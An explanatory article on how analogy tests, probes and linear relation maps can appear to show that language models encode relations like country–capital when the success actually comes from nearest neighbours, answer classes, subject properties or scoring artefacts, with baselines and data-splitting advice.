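# Testing whether language models encode relations: analogy tests, probes and the nearest-neighbour problem

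## What a relation test is and how it can succeed without a relation

A relation test checks whether the numbers inside a language model encode a link that holds between many pairs of words, such as the link between a country and its capital or between a verb and its past tense. The tester picks a query word, such as *France*, specifies the relation, and sees whether a calculation on the model's numbers returns the right partner, *Paris*. Researchers run these tests on word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and on the internal activations of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A high score may not be evidence that the model has encoded the relation, because a calculation can return *Paris* in several ways, and most of them involve no link between countries and capitals.

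### Word vectors, hidden states and offsets

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A network learns these numbers from text by adjusting them to predict which words occur together. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) uses vectors from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next. The network received no information about grammar or meaning, but words that appear in similar contexts still end up with similar vectors. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) notes that words of one category, such as country names or university names, tend to form a cluster.

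Three numbers fix a point in a room, and three hundred fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but where the same geometry applies. The usual measure of closeness there is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. A word's nearest neighbour is the vocabulary word with the highest cosine to it. For *France*, that may well be another country. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) gives *Italy* as a typical similar word.

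A transformer also starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), but a stack of layers then revises these vectors. A final step turns the last token's final vector into a prediction of the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) examines GPT-J, an open model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. A hidden state depends on the preceding text, so *Paris* gets different numbers after "the Texas town of" than after "the capital of France is". When a name spans several tokens, researchers usually read the hidden state at the last one, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Work on factual knowledge calls the query word the subject and the answer the object.

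The offset of a pair is the answer's vector minus the query word's, such as *Paris* − *France*. The cosine formula can compare two offsets just as it compares two words, but it then measures how alike two relations are, such as France to Paris and Germany to Berlin, rather than how alike two things are, such as France and Germany. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) traces this distinction to the psychologist Gentner, whose standard case is the atom and the solar system. An electron has few attributes in common with a planet, but the analogy holds because electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun.

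### The 2013 claim

The idea that an arrow between two points could represent a relation is older than word vectors. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, credit it to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that two pairs of words are analogous to the extent that their difference vectors are similar. Under this proposal, four words in a perfect analogy form the corners of a parallelogram.

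Mikolov and colleagues revived the idea with vectors learned from news text. Their best-known example takes the vector for *king*, subtracts *man* and adds *woman*; the result, they reported, is "very close to" *queen*. Their method assumes that all pairs in a relation differ by one constant offset. To answer "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", it computes

$$y = x_{woman} - x_{man} + x_{king}$$

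and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine to $y$, since no word is likely to sit at $y$ exactly. A test of this kind, which computes a vector and counts the nearest vocabulary item as its answer, is a retrieval test.

People understandably took this as evidence that relations are directions in space. If every male word differs from its female counterpart by the same offset, then an offset measured on *man* and *woman* should carry *king* to *queen*, even though neither of those words was used to measure it. The example behaves that way, in vectors learned through plain word prediction. If this reading is right, a system that represents words well also represents relations without having to learn them separately, the possibility that interested Chen and colleagues. The broader idea survives as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level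 concepts as directions or subspaces of their activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as now "not one hypothesis but a family".

Constant offsets make the retrieval test succeed, but the test can also succeed without them. It computes a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions and records only which word is nearest, not how near that word is or whether the two offsets are parallel. The search also excludes the words in the question, as Mikolov and colleagues mention in passing in *Efficient Estimation*. So a point "lands near *queen*" if it is closer to *queen* than to any other remaining word, which can happen for reasons that aren't evidence of a relation.

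### Four ways of reaching Paris

With *Germany* and *Berlin* as the example pair and *France* as the query word, the test computes *Berlin* − *Germany* + *France*. Suppose the nearest permitted word is *Paris*.

The test may return *Paris* simply because it is the closest permitted word to *France*. If the offset *Berlin* − *Germany* is short, adding it to *France* hardly moves the point, and the search returns whichever permitted word is nearest to *France*. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the example of *scream* and *screaming*, which are so similar that the test can return the right form even when the offsets of different verbs disagree. One can check for this by dropping the example pair and searching for the nearest neighbour of *France*. If the search still returns *Paris*, the offset was not needed to find it.

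Suppose the calculation no longer returns *Paris* when the example pair is removed. The offset then matters, but perhaps only because it leads from the region of countries to the region of capitals. On this answer-class explanation, the calculation reaches words of the right kind but cannot choose among them, so *Paris* wins only if it happens to be the capital closest to the resulting point. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) point out in *Analogies minus analogy test* that two clusters are enough to make offsets look alike, because every offset runs from one cluster to the other, even for mismatched pairs such as *France* to *London* and *China* to *Ottawa*.

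Offsets can agree even when the vectors contain no information about which capital belongs to which country. Suppose each country's vector is two units of a shared "country" component plus one unit of a word-specific component, and each capital's vector is built the same way from a shared "capital" component, with all components at right angles. The offsets France–Paris and Germany–Berlin then have a cosine of 0.8, which looks like strong agreement, but so do the mismatched offsets France–Berlin and Canada–Rome. *Berlin* − *Germany* + *France* is also exactly as close to *Beijing* as to *Paris*. If each capital instead has the same word-specific component as its country, the true offsets become identical, the mismatched ones still have a cosine of 0.8, and the sum equals *Paris*.

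We can therefore separate the two cases by pairing the same words wrongly and checking whether the offsets become less parallel. Fournier and colleagues call the property being tested pairing consistency. If it holds, moving from *France* in the common direction should pass closer to *Paris* than to *Beijing* or any other capital. Putting a wrong example pair into the retrieval test is not enough, because in the second set of invented vectors, *Ottawa* − *Germany* + *France* is still nearest to *Paris* once the search skips *Ottawa*.

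That second set also shows that the vectors in a pair can be close for a legitimate reason. If *Paris* differs from *France* mainly in being a capital, their vectors should be alike in other respects. This likeness becomes a problem when it is enough to produce the answer by itself.

The third explanation matters mostly for transformers. By the middle layers, the hidden state at *France* may already carry a lot of information about France, such as its language, its continent, its food and Paris. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work for an account of factual recall in which the model first adds many attributes to the subject's state, in a lookup that depends largely on the name. Information about the relation travels separately to the end of the prompt, where attention heads (components that copy information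 between positions) extract the requested attribute. A tester who trains a reading device on the state at *France* may then get *Paris* because Paris is prominent in that state, whichever relation the device is meant to read. Under this subject-property explanation, the device returns the right partner, unlike under the answer-class explanation, and *Paris* need not be near *France* as a vector, but the result does not depend on the relation.

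To separate this from relation encoding, the tester keeps the subject and changes the relation. Rohweder and colleagues remove the relation altogether, using the neutral prompt "France is known for" to see what information the state makes available when the prompt specifies no relation. Christ and colleagues instead take a linear relation map fitted for one relation and apply it to the subjects of another. Such a map is a matrix and a constant vector that turn a subject's hidden state into a prediction of its object. If a map fitted to give the country of a capital city also gives the country of a dish, it extracts something like "the country that goes with this", which is broader than the relation it was fitted for.

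Relation encoding, finally, is structure that the pairs of a relation share, that selects the right partner, and that gives a different answer when the relation changes. Each explanation, taken alone, makes its own predictions when the tester alters the question:

| Change to the test | Neighbour | Answer class | Subject property | Relation encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove whatever specifies the relation | *Paris* | No reason to expect a capital | *Paris* | No reason to expect *Paris* |
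| Ask for the capitals of Italy, Canada and Japan | The closest word to each | Capitals, matched to countries by luck | Whatever stands out for each | *Rome*, *Ottawa*, *Tokyo* |
| Ask for the currency of France | *Paris* | Some country's currency | *Paris* | *franc* or *euro* |
| Ask for Australia's capital, then its largest city | The same word twice | Cities, not reliably Australian | The same word twice | *Canberra*, then *Sydney* |

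The last row is needed because Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France, so no test on France alone can tell those relations apart. Real successes will also often have more than one cause. For example, an offset could lead to the region of cities, and a component shared with *France* could then pick out *Paris*. That combination would get most capitals right but still fail on Australia.

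The subject-property explanation and relation encoding can both be true of one model, in different parts of the network. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) develops a theory in which the subject's vector holds the answer to every relation, each as a component that a linear map can extract. Rohweder and colleagues describe this kind of storage as one where a later part of the network selects among the components according to the relation. A test applied only to the subject's vector would then find the stored properties but miss the step that uses the relation.

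### Readable, organised, used

"The model encodes the capital-of relation" can mean at least three things, and papers often report evidence for one as evidence for another.

It can mean that the relation is readable: some procedure recovers *Paris* from the representation of *France*. The standard procedure is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. How much can be read depends on how powerful the procedure is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before a linear decoder could recover it. One reason to prefer linear probes is that a sufficiently complex probe may do such processing itself. Readability is a weak requirement, since in the neighbour case *Paris* can be read from *France*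 just by looking up the nearest word.

The 2013 claim was stronger. It was that the relation organises the space, with the relation's pairs arranged in a common way. The simplest such arrangement is a constant offset, and another would be one linear map that serves all the pairs. A relation can be readable without organising the space. For example, if a representation keeps the countries well apart but contains nothing about capitals, a probe trained on every country could still memorise the right capital for each one. It would fail on any country left out of training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the general form of this problem, in which a probe reaches high accuracy by memorising the identities of words. Success on pairs the probe never saw is better evidence, though a common arrangement of answer classes can also produce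 some of that success.

Neither of these shows whether the model uses the relation, meaning that its later computation depends on the information when it produces an answer. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may hold relevant information in an easily readable form even if no later computation uses it. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding on which a system represents a feature only if it uses the information its activations carry about that feature to perform the task. Even without that criterion, testing what a state contains requires a different experiment from testing what the model does with it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the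 later states or the behaviour change as expected.

Whether a model uses stored information is also a separate question from how that information is organised. A model might store France–Paris and Germany–Berlin as unrelated associations, with no arrangement common to the pairs, and still rely on each of them whenever it answers. Conversely, parallel offsets might be a by-product of how texts mention countries and cities, with no later layer depending on them. Fixed word vectors don't compute anything themselves, so the question of use applies only once somebody builds a system on top of them. It does apply to a transformer, but a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, the tester has to alter the state at *France* so that it carries *Rome* instead of *Paris*, let the model finish the sentence, and see which city it names.

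## Choosing word pairs that can expose a false success

The choice of word pairs limits what a score can show, because a test can separate two explanations of a correct answer only if they predict different answers for some of the pairs. For example, Australia can separate the capital-of relation from the largest-city relation because Canberra is not its largest city, whereas Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France. Researchers have mostly reused a few sets of pairs, each with its own weaknesses.

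### The sets in common use

The Google analogy set, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, has 14 categories. Nine concern word forms, such as *banana* and *bananas*, and five concern meaning, such as *Athens* and *Greece*. Each question joins two pairs from one category, so 23 pairs of common capitals and their countries make 23 × 22 = 506 questions. The categories differ greatly in size, and Linzen lists 506 questions about gender (*boy*, *girl*) but 4,524 in the category of all capitals.

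Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

- inflection, such as *strong* and *stronger*
- derivation, such as *life* and *lifeless*
- lexicographic relations, the kind a thesaurus records, such as *sofa* and *couch*
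- encyclopedic relations, which are facts about the world, such as *fox* and *den*

Gladkova and colleagues trained word vectors with GloVe, a standard method. Accuracy was 80.4% on the Google questions but only 28.5% on those in BATS. The high score therefore depended heavily on which relations the Google set includes.

BATS contains only true pairs. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, added 50 more to each relation, then made wrong pairs by combining every first word in a relation with every second word. They labelled a combination as unrelated if it was not on their list. For capitals, this gives mismatched pairs such as *Athens* and *France*, which can serve as a control for the answer-class explanation. But the wrong pairs far outnumber the true ones. Derivational relations start at 101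 true pairs and 9,999 wrong ones, so a classifier that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 99% of the time.

Word pairs for testing transformers usually come from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which assembled 47 relations to test linear relation maps. Of these, 26 are factual, 8 are commonsense, 6 are linguistic and 7 are about biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. The number of pairs ranges from 19 for some relations to 994 for people and their mothers. Each relation has a sentence template. For example, the model should complete "Miles Davis plays the" with *trumpet*.

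Hernandez and colleagues test each model only on the pairs it completes correctly, so that facts the model gets wrong don't lower the map's score. As a result, two models are scored on different sets of people. GPT-J correctly named about 183 of the 994 mothers on average, and LLaMA-13B about 614.

### Averages, ambiguity and shared letters

An average over all the Google questions weights each category by its size. Raising the gender score from 0% to 100% adds 506 correct answers, about as many as raising the score on the all-capitals category by 11 percentage points. According to Gladkova and colleagues, the two capital categories make up about 57% of the questions on meaning. They found only one earlier study that reported the Google categories separately, and its scores ranged from about 11% to 99%. The remedy is to score each relation separately, weight the relations equally in any average,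 and publish the separate scores with it.

Some questions have several valid answers, such as one that asks for a city in Illinois. Linzen found that accuracy on American cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when he reversed the questions to ask for the city instead of the state. He attributes this to the many cities in each state, which make it unlikely that two city–state pairs have the same offset. The scoring may also lower accuracy, since it counts only one city as correct. But multiple answers can't fully explain why reversed questions are harder, because accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 0.90 to 0.53, and a country normally has one capital.

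BATS accepts more than one correct answer, so both *mammal* and *canine* count as categories for *dog*. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues instead enter each alternative as a separate pair, such as *banana* with *green* and *banana* with *yellow*. Separate pairs work when the task is to decide whether two given words are related, but not when it is to return a single word. They also require complete lists. If a list has *apple* with *red* and *grass* with *green* but omits *apple* with *green*, the procedure for making wrong pairs will label that true pair as unrelated.

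The query word can also be ambiguous. For example, *walks* is both a verb and a plural noun. For the inflection and derivation parts of BATS, Gladkova and colleagues excluded words that the lexical database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. They did not do this for animals, because *dog* and *cat* are also verbs, and excluding such words would have left rare ones like *aardvark*, whose rarity also lowers scores.

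Word pairs are also flawed when the answer shares letters or tokens with the query word. Christ and colleagues found that a map fitted to give the first letter of a word also worked well for superlatives. They think this is because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. If the scoring looks only at the first token, a map can get *strongest* from *strong* by copying, with no information about superlatives. Copying can also work for theorems named after mathematicians, because the query usually contains the answer. Christ and colleagues found that maps for such relations were interchangeable even when the relations had nothing else in common.

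A tester can detect copying by scoring a baseline that repeats the query's first token, then separately scoring the model on pairs where that baseline fails, such as *bad* and *worst*. Shared letters can also cause failures in retrieval tests. With *cherry* and *red* as the example pair, one of Gladkova and colleagues' models typically answered *potatoes* for *potato* instead of *brown*. They suggest excluding other forms of the question's words from the possible answers, which is sensible for colours but would rule out the correct answer in a test of plurals.

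### When many subjects share an answer

The 47-relation set contains 947 landmarks on only five continents. Rohweder and colleagues use the term object cardinality, $k$, for the mean number of subjects per distinct answer. It is 189.4 for landmarks and continents and 1.0 for countries and capitals. When $k$ is high, a map has few answers to choose from and may often be right while using little information about the subject.

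Since $k$ is an average, it doesn't show whether one answer dominates. The set pairs 919 people with about 30 native languages, so choosing a language at random would be right roughly 3% of the time. But in a subset of 100 people that Rohweder and colleagues examined, 69 are native French speakers. A map that always returned *French* would score 69% on that subset.

This score is the majority-answer baseline, the share of pairs a method would get right by always giving the most frequent answer. Suppose a linear relation map is right for 80 of the 100 people. That is far better than random guessing but only 11 people better than always answering *French*. If the map is right for all 69 French speakers, it is right for just 11 of the other 31, or 35%. The 35% shows much better than the 80% whether the map can identify a particular person's language.

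Christ and colleagues trained a compact model to produce linear maps for 79 relations. On pairs left out of training, the maps gave the right answer 42% of the time on average, against 30% for a baseline that gives every subject the relation's most frequent answer. The maps beat this baseline on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. Hernandez and colleagues ran a similar check by keeping only the constant vector from each map, so that every subject of a relation got the same output. This output still matched GPT-J's answer 17% of the time on average.

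A large share of common answers does not explain every success. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found only a weak association between $k$ and faithfulness. The map for capitals reached 0.88 even though no two countries in the set share a capital.

### Weak first tokens and competing names

A transformer produces its answer one token at a time, and Hernandez and colleagues count a map's prediction as correct if it matches the first token. This test works well for an answer like *trumpet*, but when the answer is a university, the first token is often just "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B gave that token for 54 of 91 people.

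Faithfulness here means agreement with the model's own answer, so a map that always returned "University" would score 54/91 = 0.593. The fitted map's reported score is 0.59. This doesn't prove that the fitted map ignores the person, but the score is no evidence that it does more than return "University". A majority-answer baseline has to use the same tokens as the scoring. A baseline computed on full names would not have revealed the problem, because the 91 people attended 69 different universities and $k$ is only 1.3.

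The perfect faithfulness score of 1.0 for presidents' birth years was even less meaningful. The model's tokeniser treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the map and the model both predicted a space. When Rohweder and colleagues put the space in the prompt, faithfulness dropped to 0.74.

To find such relations in advance, they calculate the share of distinct answers whose first token also begins another answer. This share is 45% for universities and 61% for mothers, and it exceeds 25% in 6 of the 47 relations. First-token scoring can also reject a correct answer. If the target is "New Delhi", a map that returns "Delhi" fails. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers but do not test a method for it. Scoring complete answers isn't simple, because a linear map predicts the state that produces the next token, and that state may not contain the rest of the name.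 A simpler precaution is to keep only answers whose first token is unique within the relation.

Rohweder and colleagues also warn that the model may take the query word to mean something else. The set lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but when they read out the tokens that the model's state at his name made most available, the top one was "whistlebl". They think the surname had led the model to a law firm called Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel they got "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel, and for the star "rho01 Cnc" they got words about computer-controlled machining. These identifications are inferred from a few tokens, but the pattern is plausible because the last part of a name seems to count most.

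If a model links the name Thommessen to the wrong person, a wrong answer is little evidence of whether the model encodes occupations. Keeping only correctly answered pairs doesn't remove every such case, because the model might answer "actor" simply because actors are common in the examples. Gladkova and colleagues had already left the prophet Muhammad out of their occupation pairs because so many people share his name. But no list can prevent mistaken identities for every model, since two models may link the same name to different people. Rohweder and colleagues therefore recommend checking which entity each model associates with a name, and counting mistaken identities separately from failures to find the answer.

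### Splitting the pairs

Good pairs can still give a false success if the same words appear in training and testing. In the Google set, each of the 23 common capitals appears in 44 of the 506 questions, 22 times in the example pair and 22 times in the pair to complete. If a tester shuffles the questions and holds out a quarter, every pair in the held-out questions will also have appeared in training. A probe could then succeed by memorising words. The tester has to divide the material before making questions from it, and can do so in four ways:

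| What the tester holds out | What success supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | The method works on unseen combinations | It met both words in other pairs |
| Query words, with all their pairs | It works on new subjects | It sorts them among answers it has already met |
| Answers, with all their subjects | It can reach new answers | The answer is near the query word or prominent in its representation |
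| Whole relations | It works beyond the relations it was trained on | A training relation was almost the same |

For a one-to-one relation such as country and capital, holding out query words also holds out their answers. For a relation such as person and native language, splitting by query word differs from splitting by answer, because a split by answer must keep all the French speakers together. A relation with only two answers, such as name and gender, can't support a split by answer. Where a query word has several valid answers, even a split by pair can put *banana* and *green* in training and *banana* and *yellow* in the test. If the scoring uses only first tokens, a split by answer must also keep answers that share a first token, such as "University", on the same side.

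Splitting the pairs by relation supports the broadest claim but is easy to get wrong. The extended set of Christ and colleagues includes both the year a war started and the year it ended. A random split can put one of these relations in training and the other in the test, where a method that returns years in general may do well. When they held out a quarter of the relations, their model produced good maps only for those very close to a training relation. Holding out all the year relations together would be a harder test.

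Some studies don't separate the pairs used for fitting from those used for testing. Rohweder and colleagues score their linear maps on every pair in a relation, including those used to fit the map, and use the same scores to choose its settings. They acknowledge that the results are therefore not evidence about new pairs. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also calculate their error on the pairs they fitted. A tester who needs to choose settings should use a third group of pairs and keep the test pairs for the final score.

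No split can make up for a lack of query words like *Australia*, whose answer changes with the relation. Of the 18 countries that the 47-relation set lists under both capital and largest city, only 9 have a capital that isn't the largest city. Rohweder and colleagues added more such countries and kept those for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left 22. They rejected the Philippines, for example, because the model gave the capital when asked for the largest city.

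## Running the retrieval test against nearest-neighbour baselines

A retrieval test needs a rule for picking one answer from the whole vocabulary. In the question "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", $a$ and $a^*$ are the example pair, $b$ is the query word and $b^*$ is the expected answer. The rule's score is evidence of a common offset only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of simpler rules that pick a nearest neighbour using only part of the example pair, or none of it.

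### Three scoring rules

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, compared three rules. Each gives every word $x$ a score and returns the word with the highest:

$$\text{3CosAdd:}\quad \cos(x,\; a^* - a + b)$$

$$\text{PairDirection:}\quad \cos(x - b,\; a^* - a)$$

$$\text{3CosMul:}\quad \frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

3CosAdd is the calculation behind *king* − *man* + *woman*. PairDirection compares only direction, so a word $x$ scores well if the step from $b$ to $x$ is parallel to the step from $a$ to $a^*$, however far $x$ is from $b$. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used both rules in 2013, on different sets of questions, though their paper doesn't mention PairDirection.

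PairDirection does much worse than 3CosAdd on the Google questions, although it seems to test parallel offsets more directly. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with Mikolov and colleagues' word2vec program and searched a vocabulary of 189,533 words. 3CosAdd was right 62.7% of the time and PairDirection 14.5%. Their explanation is that for *man*, *woman* and *king*, PairDirection tends to find a word that is female but not necessarily royal. PairDirection did better than 3CosAdd (44.8% against 38.5%) on a task that supplies the candidate pairs and only requires ranking them. Those candidates are already related to the query word, so the method mainly has to compare directions.

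Much of 3CosAdd's success on the open vocabulary depends on its preference for words near $b$. Even if the offsets agree, direction alone may not pick out the right word, because one of the many wrong candidates may lie in a slightly more parallel direction.

Levy and Goldberg proposed 3CosMul as an alternative to 3CosAdd. When all vectors have length 1, 3CosAdd scores a word by adding its similarities to $b$ and $a^*$ and subtracting its similarity to $a$, so one large similarity can decide the result. Asked for the partner of *Baghdad* given *London* and *England*, 3CosAdd returned *Mosul* because Mosul is more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is. 3CosMul multiplies instead, which gives the smaller similarities more influence. With vectors that directly record how strongly a word is associated with each context, 3CosMul scores *Iraq* at 0.259 and *Mosul* at 0.236.

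Cosines in word2vec vectors can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They report that *Iraq* scores higher than *Mosul* in these vectors too, but their figures use the unscaled cosines. With the rescaling, *Mosul* still scores higher, at about 0.87 compared with 0.83 for *Iraq*. This may help explain why 3CosMul raised accuracy on the Google questions only from 62.7% to 66.7% with word2vec, but from 45.1% to 68.2% with the direct vectors.

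### What excluding the question's words can hide

Researchers normally remove $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ from the possible answers before applying any of these rules. A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Take three dimensions and a vocabulary of five words:

$$a=(0,1,0)\qquad a^*=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$$

$$b=(1,0,0)\qquad b^*=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$$

The fifth word is a distractor at $(0,0,1)$. The example offset is $a^*-a=(0,-0.2,0.6)$, and the offset the test should recover is $b^*-b=(-0.2,0.6,0)$. Their cosine is −0.3, so the two pairs do not share a direction and a test of common offsets should fail.

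3CosAdd computes the point $a^*-a+b=(1,-0.2,0.6)$. With the three input words excluded, $b^*$ has a cosine of 0.57 to this point and the distractor has 0.51, so the answer counts as correct. If the input words are allowed, $b$ ranks first with 0.85. Adding the offset $a^*-a$ hardly moves the point away from the query word $b$, and $b^*$ ranks second because it was already close to $b$.

Linzen proposed baselines that reveal this kind of success. They exclude the same three words but search around a different point:

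| Rule | Search around | Cosine of $b^*$ | Cosine of distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | $a^*-a+b$ | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Only-b | $b$ | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Ignore-a | $a^*+b$ | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Add-opposite | $-(a^*-a)+b$ | 0.78 | −0.51 |

All three baselines return $b^*$ by wider margins than the offset method. Even moving in the opposite direction works better, because the example offset pointed slightly the wrong way. 3CosMul also returns $b^*$, by 0.83 to 0.80. Only PairDirection gives the wrong answer here, as it should when the offsets disagree. It scores the distractor at 0.67 and $b^*$ at −0.3.

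### How much the offset adds

Linzen ran these comparisons on the 14 Google categories, using three sets of word2vec vectors with different context window sizes. With a window of five words on either side, the offset method averaged 0.60 across categories, which was 0.36 above Only-b (the plain neighbour baseline) and 0.29 above Ignore-a. The example pair therefore contributed a good deal on average, and the offset method beat the baselines in every category.

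But the margin varied widely. For plurals, Only-b reached 0.70 with no example pair, and Add-opposite still reached 0.45. A high plural score may show only that a noun's plural tends to be close to its singular. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there is harder to attribute to neighbours.

Ignore-a beat Only-b in ten of the 14 categories. Adding $a^*$ moves the search towards words of the right kind, so a word that resembles both *Berlin* and *France* is quite likely to be *Paris*. A method may beat Only-b for this reason alone. Linzen recommends always reporting Only-b, and possibly Ignore-a too. It makes sense to report Ignore-a as standard where the answers form an obvious class.

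Accounting for the baselines can also reverse a comparison between models. The vectors with the two-word window had the lowest overall accuracy, 0.53, but the largest gains over both baselines, 0.42 over Only-b and 0.41 over Ignore-a. The ten-word vectors scored 0.58, with gains of only 0.33 and 0.26. The gains therefore give more evidence of consistent offsets in the two-word vectors, despite their lower accuracy.

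Linzen also reversed each question, so that *scream* to *screaming* became *screaming* to *scream*. Reversal changes only the sign of the offset, so a method that measured offset consistency alone should score the same in both directions. Accuracy fell in most categories, by 0.11 on average and most sharply for American cities.

Reversing a relation can change whether the answer is the nearest neighbour of $b$, even when the offsets remain equally consistent. For example, a state may be the nearest neighbour of a city, while the city is only one of many names near the state. Across the fourteen categories, the change in the offset method's accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in Only-b's accuracy. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the test score reflects a mixture of offset consistency and the chance that $b^*$ is the nearest neighbour of $b$.

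### Accuracy and similarity

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, examined the same dependence question by question. They ran 98,000 questions from BATS on published GloVe vectors and grouped the questions by the cosine between the query word and the answer. The table gives every second group, with 3CosAdd beside another method, LRCos:

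| Cosine of $b$ and $b^*$ | Share of questions | 3CosAdd accuracy | LRCos accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

3CosAdd usually finds close answers but almost never distant ones. Word2vec vectors gave the same pattern, with accuracy of 1.3% in the lowest of these groups and 83.5% in the highest.

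Similarity may not be the whole cause, because the groups contain different relations. Inflected forms are close to their base forms and may also have more regular offsets than, say, synonyms. Still, the result means that a low score can't show that the vectors lack a relation, because they may encode it for pairs that are too far apart for 3CosAdd to recover.

LRCos, which Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka proposed in 2016, does not use the offset. It trains a classifier on example answers, such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, then looks for the word closest to *king* that belongs to that class. It therefore combines the neighbour and answer-class explanations into a method. It answered 44.3% of the BATS questions correctly, against 26.1% for 3CosAdd and 26.7% for 3CosMul. The comparison is uneven because LRCos learns from many examples and 3CosAdd gets one pair, but it shows that a method can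 answer a large share of analogy questions without assuming that the pairs have a common offset.

Rogers and colleagues also found more direct signs of inconsistent offsets. They list ten attempts to get from *marry* to *remarry*, each using a different pair of verbs with and without *re-*. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. *Appear* and *reappear* gave *marries*, *discover* and *rediscover* gave *marrying*, and *tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so one attempt must have succeeded and nine failed because the example offsets differed.

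Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, tested how much the offset adds beyond similarity. They pooled four test sets into 152,251 questions from 147 categories and scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. Unlike accuracy, this gives partial credit for near misses.

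The baseline ranks the answer among the neighbours of $b$ and among the neighbours of $a^*$, and keeps the better rank. Searching near $a^*$ matters for questions like "*banana* is to *yellow* as *sky* is to what?", where *blue* is close to *yellow*. The comparison is demanding because choosing the better rank requires knowing the answer, so no real solver could use this baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from 3CosAdd's gives the gain from using the offset.

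The mean gain was 0.165, but it depended heavily on the type of relation:

- named entities, such as countries and capitals: 0.420
- inflection, such as *strong* and *stronger*: 0.345
- derivation, such as *happy* and *happiness*: 0.106
- other relations of meaning, such as synonyms and opposites: about zero

Among the lexical relations tested, only male–female pairs showed a clear gain. Finley and colleagues note that *king* and *queen*, the standard illustration of the method, are one of these pairs.

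Capitals and plurals show why the gain over the baseline is more informative than the score alone. For common capitals in the Google set, 3CosAdd scored 0.950 against a baseline of 0.200. For plurals, it scored 0.841, but the baseline was already 0.711. The test therefore provides little evidence either way about whether plurals share a common offset, because a category that starts at 0.711 can gain at most 0.289.

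The large gain for capitals shows that nearest neighbours alone can't explain the accuracy on that relation, but answer classes still could. Finley and colleagues' baseline searches separately around $a^*$, the example capital, and $b$, the query country. A search around their sum could find a word that is both a capital and similar to the query country. Linzen's Ignore-a baseline searches this way, and with his ten-word-window vectors it accounted for much of the accuracy on common capitals. Ruling out the answer-class explanation requires a comparison with mismatched pairs, which tests pairing consistency.

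### The case for excluding the inputs

When Linzen let the search return any word, the nearest one to the computed point was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in 5%, so at most 2% of the answers could have been right. Others also found that accuracy drops under this condition, though the size of the drop depends on the vectors and the questions. Rogers and colleagues found that 3CosAdd's accuracy on BATS fell from 26.1% to 6.0%, while LRCos stayed at about 44%.

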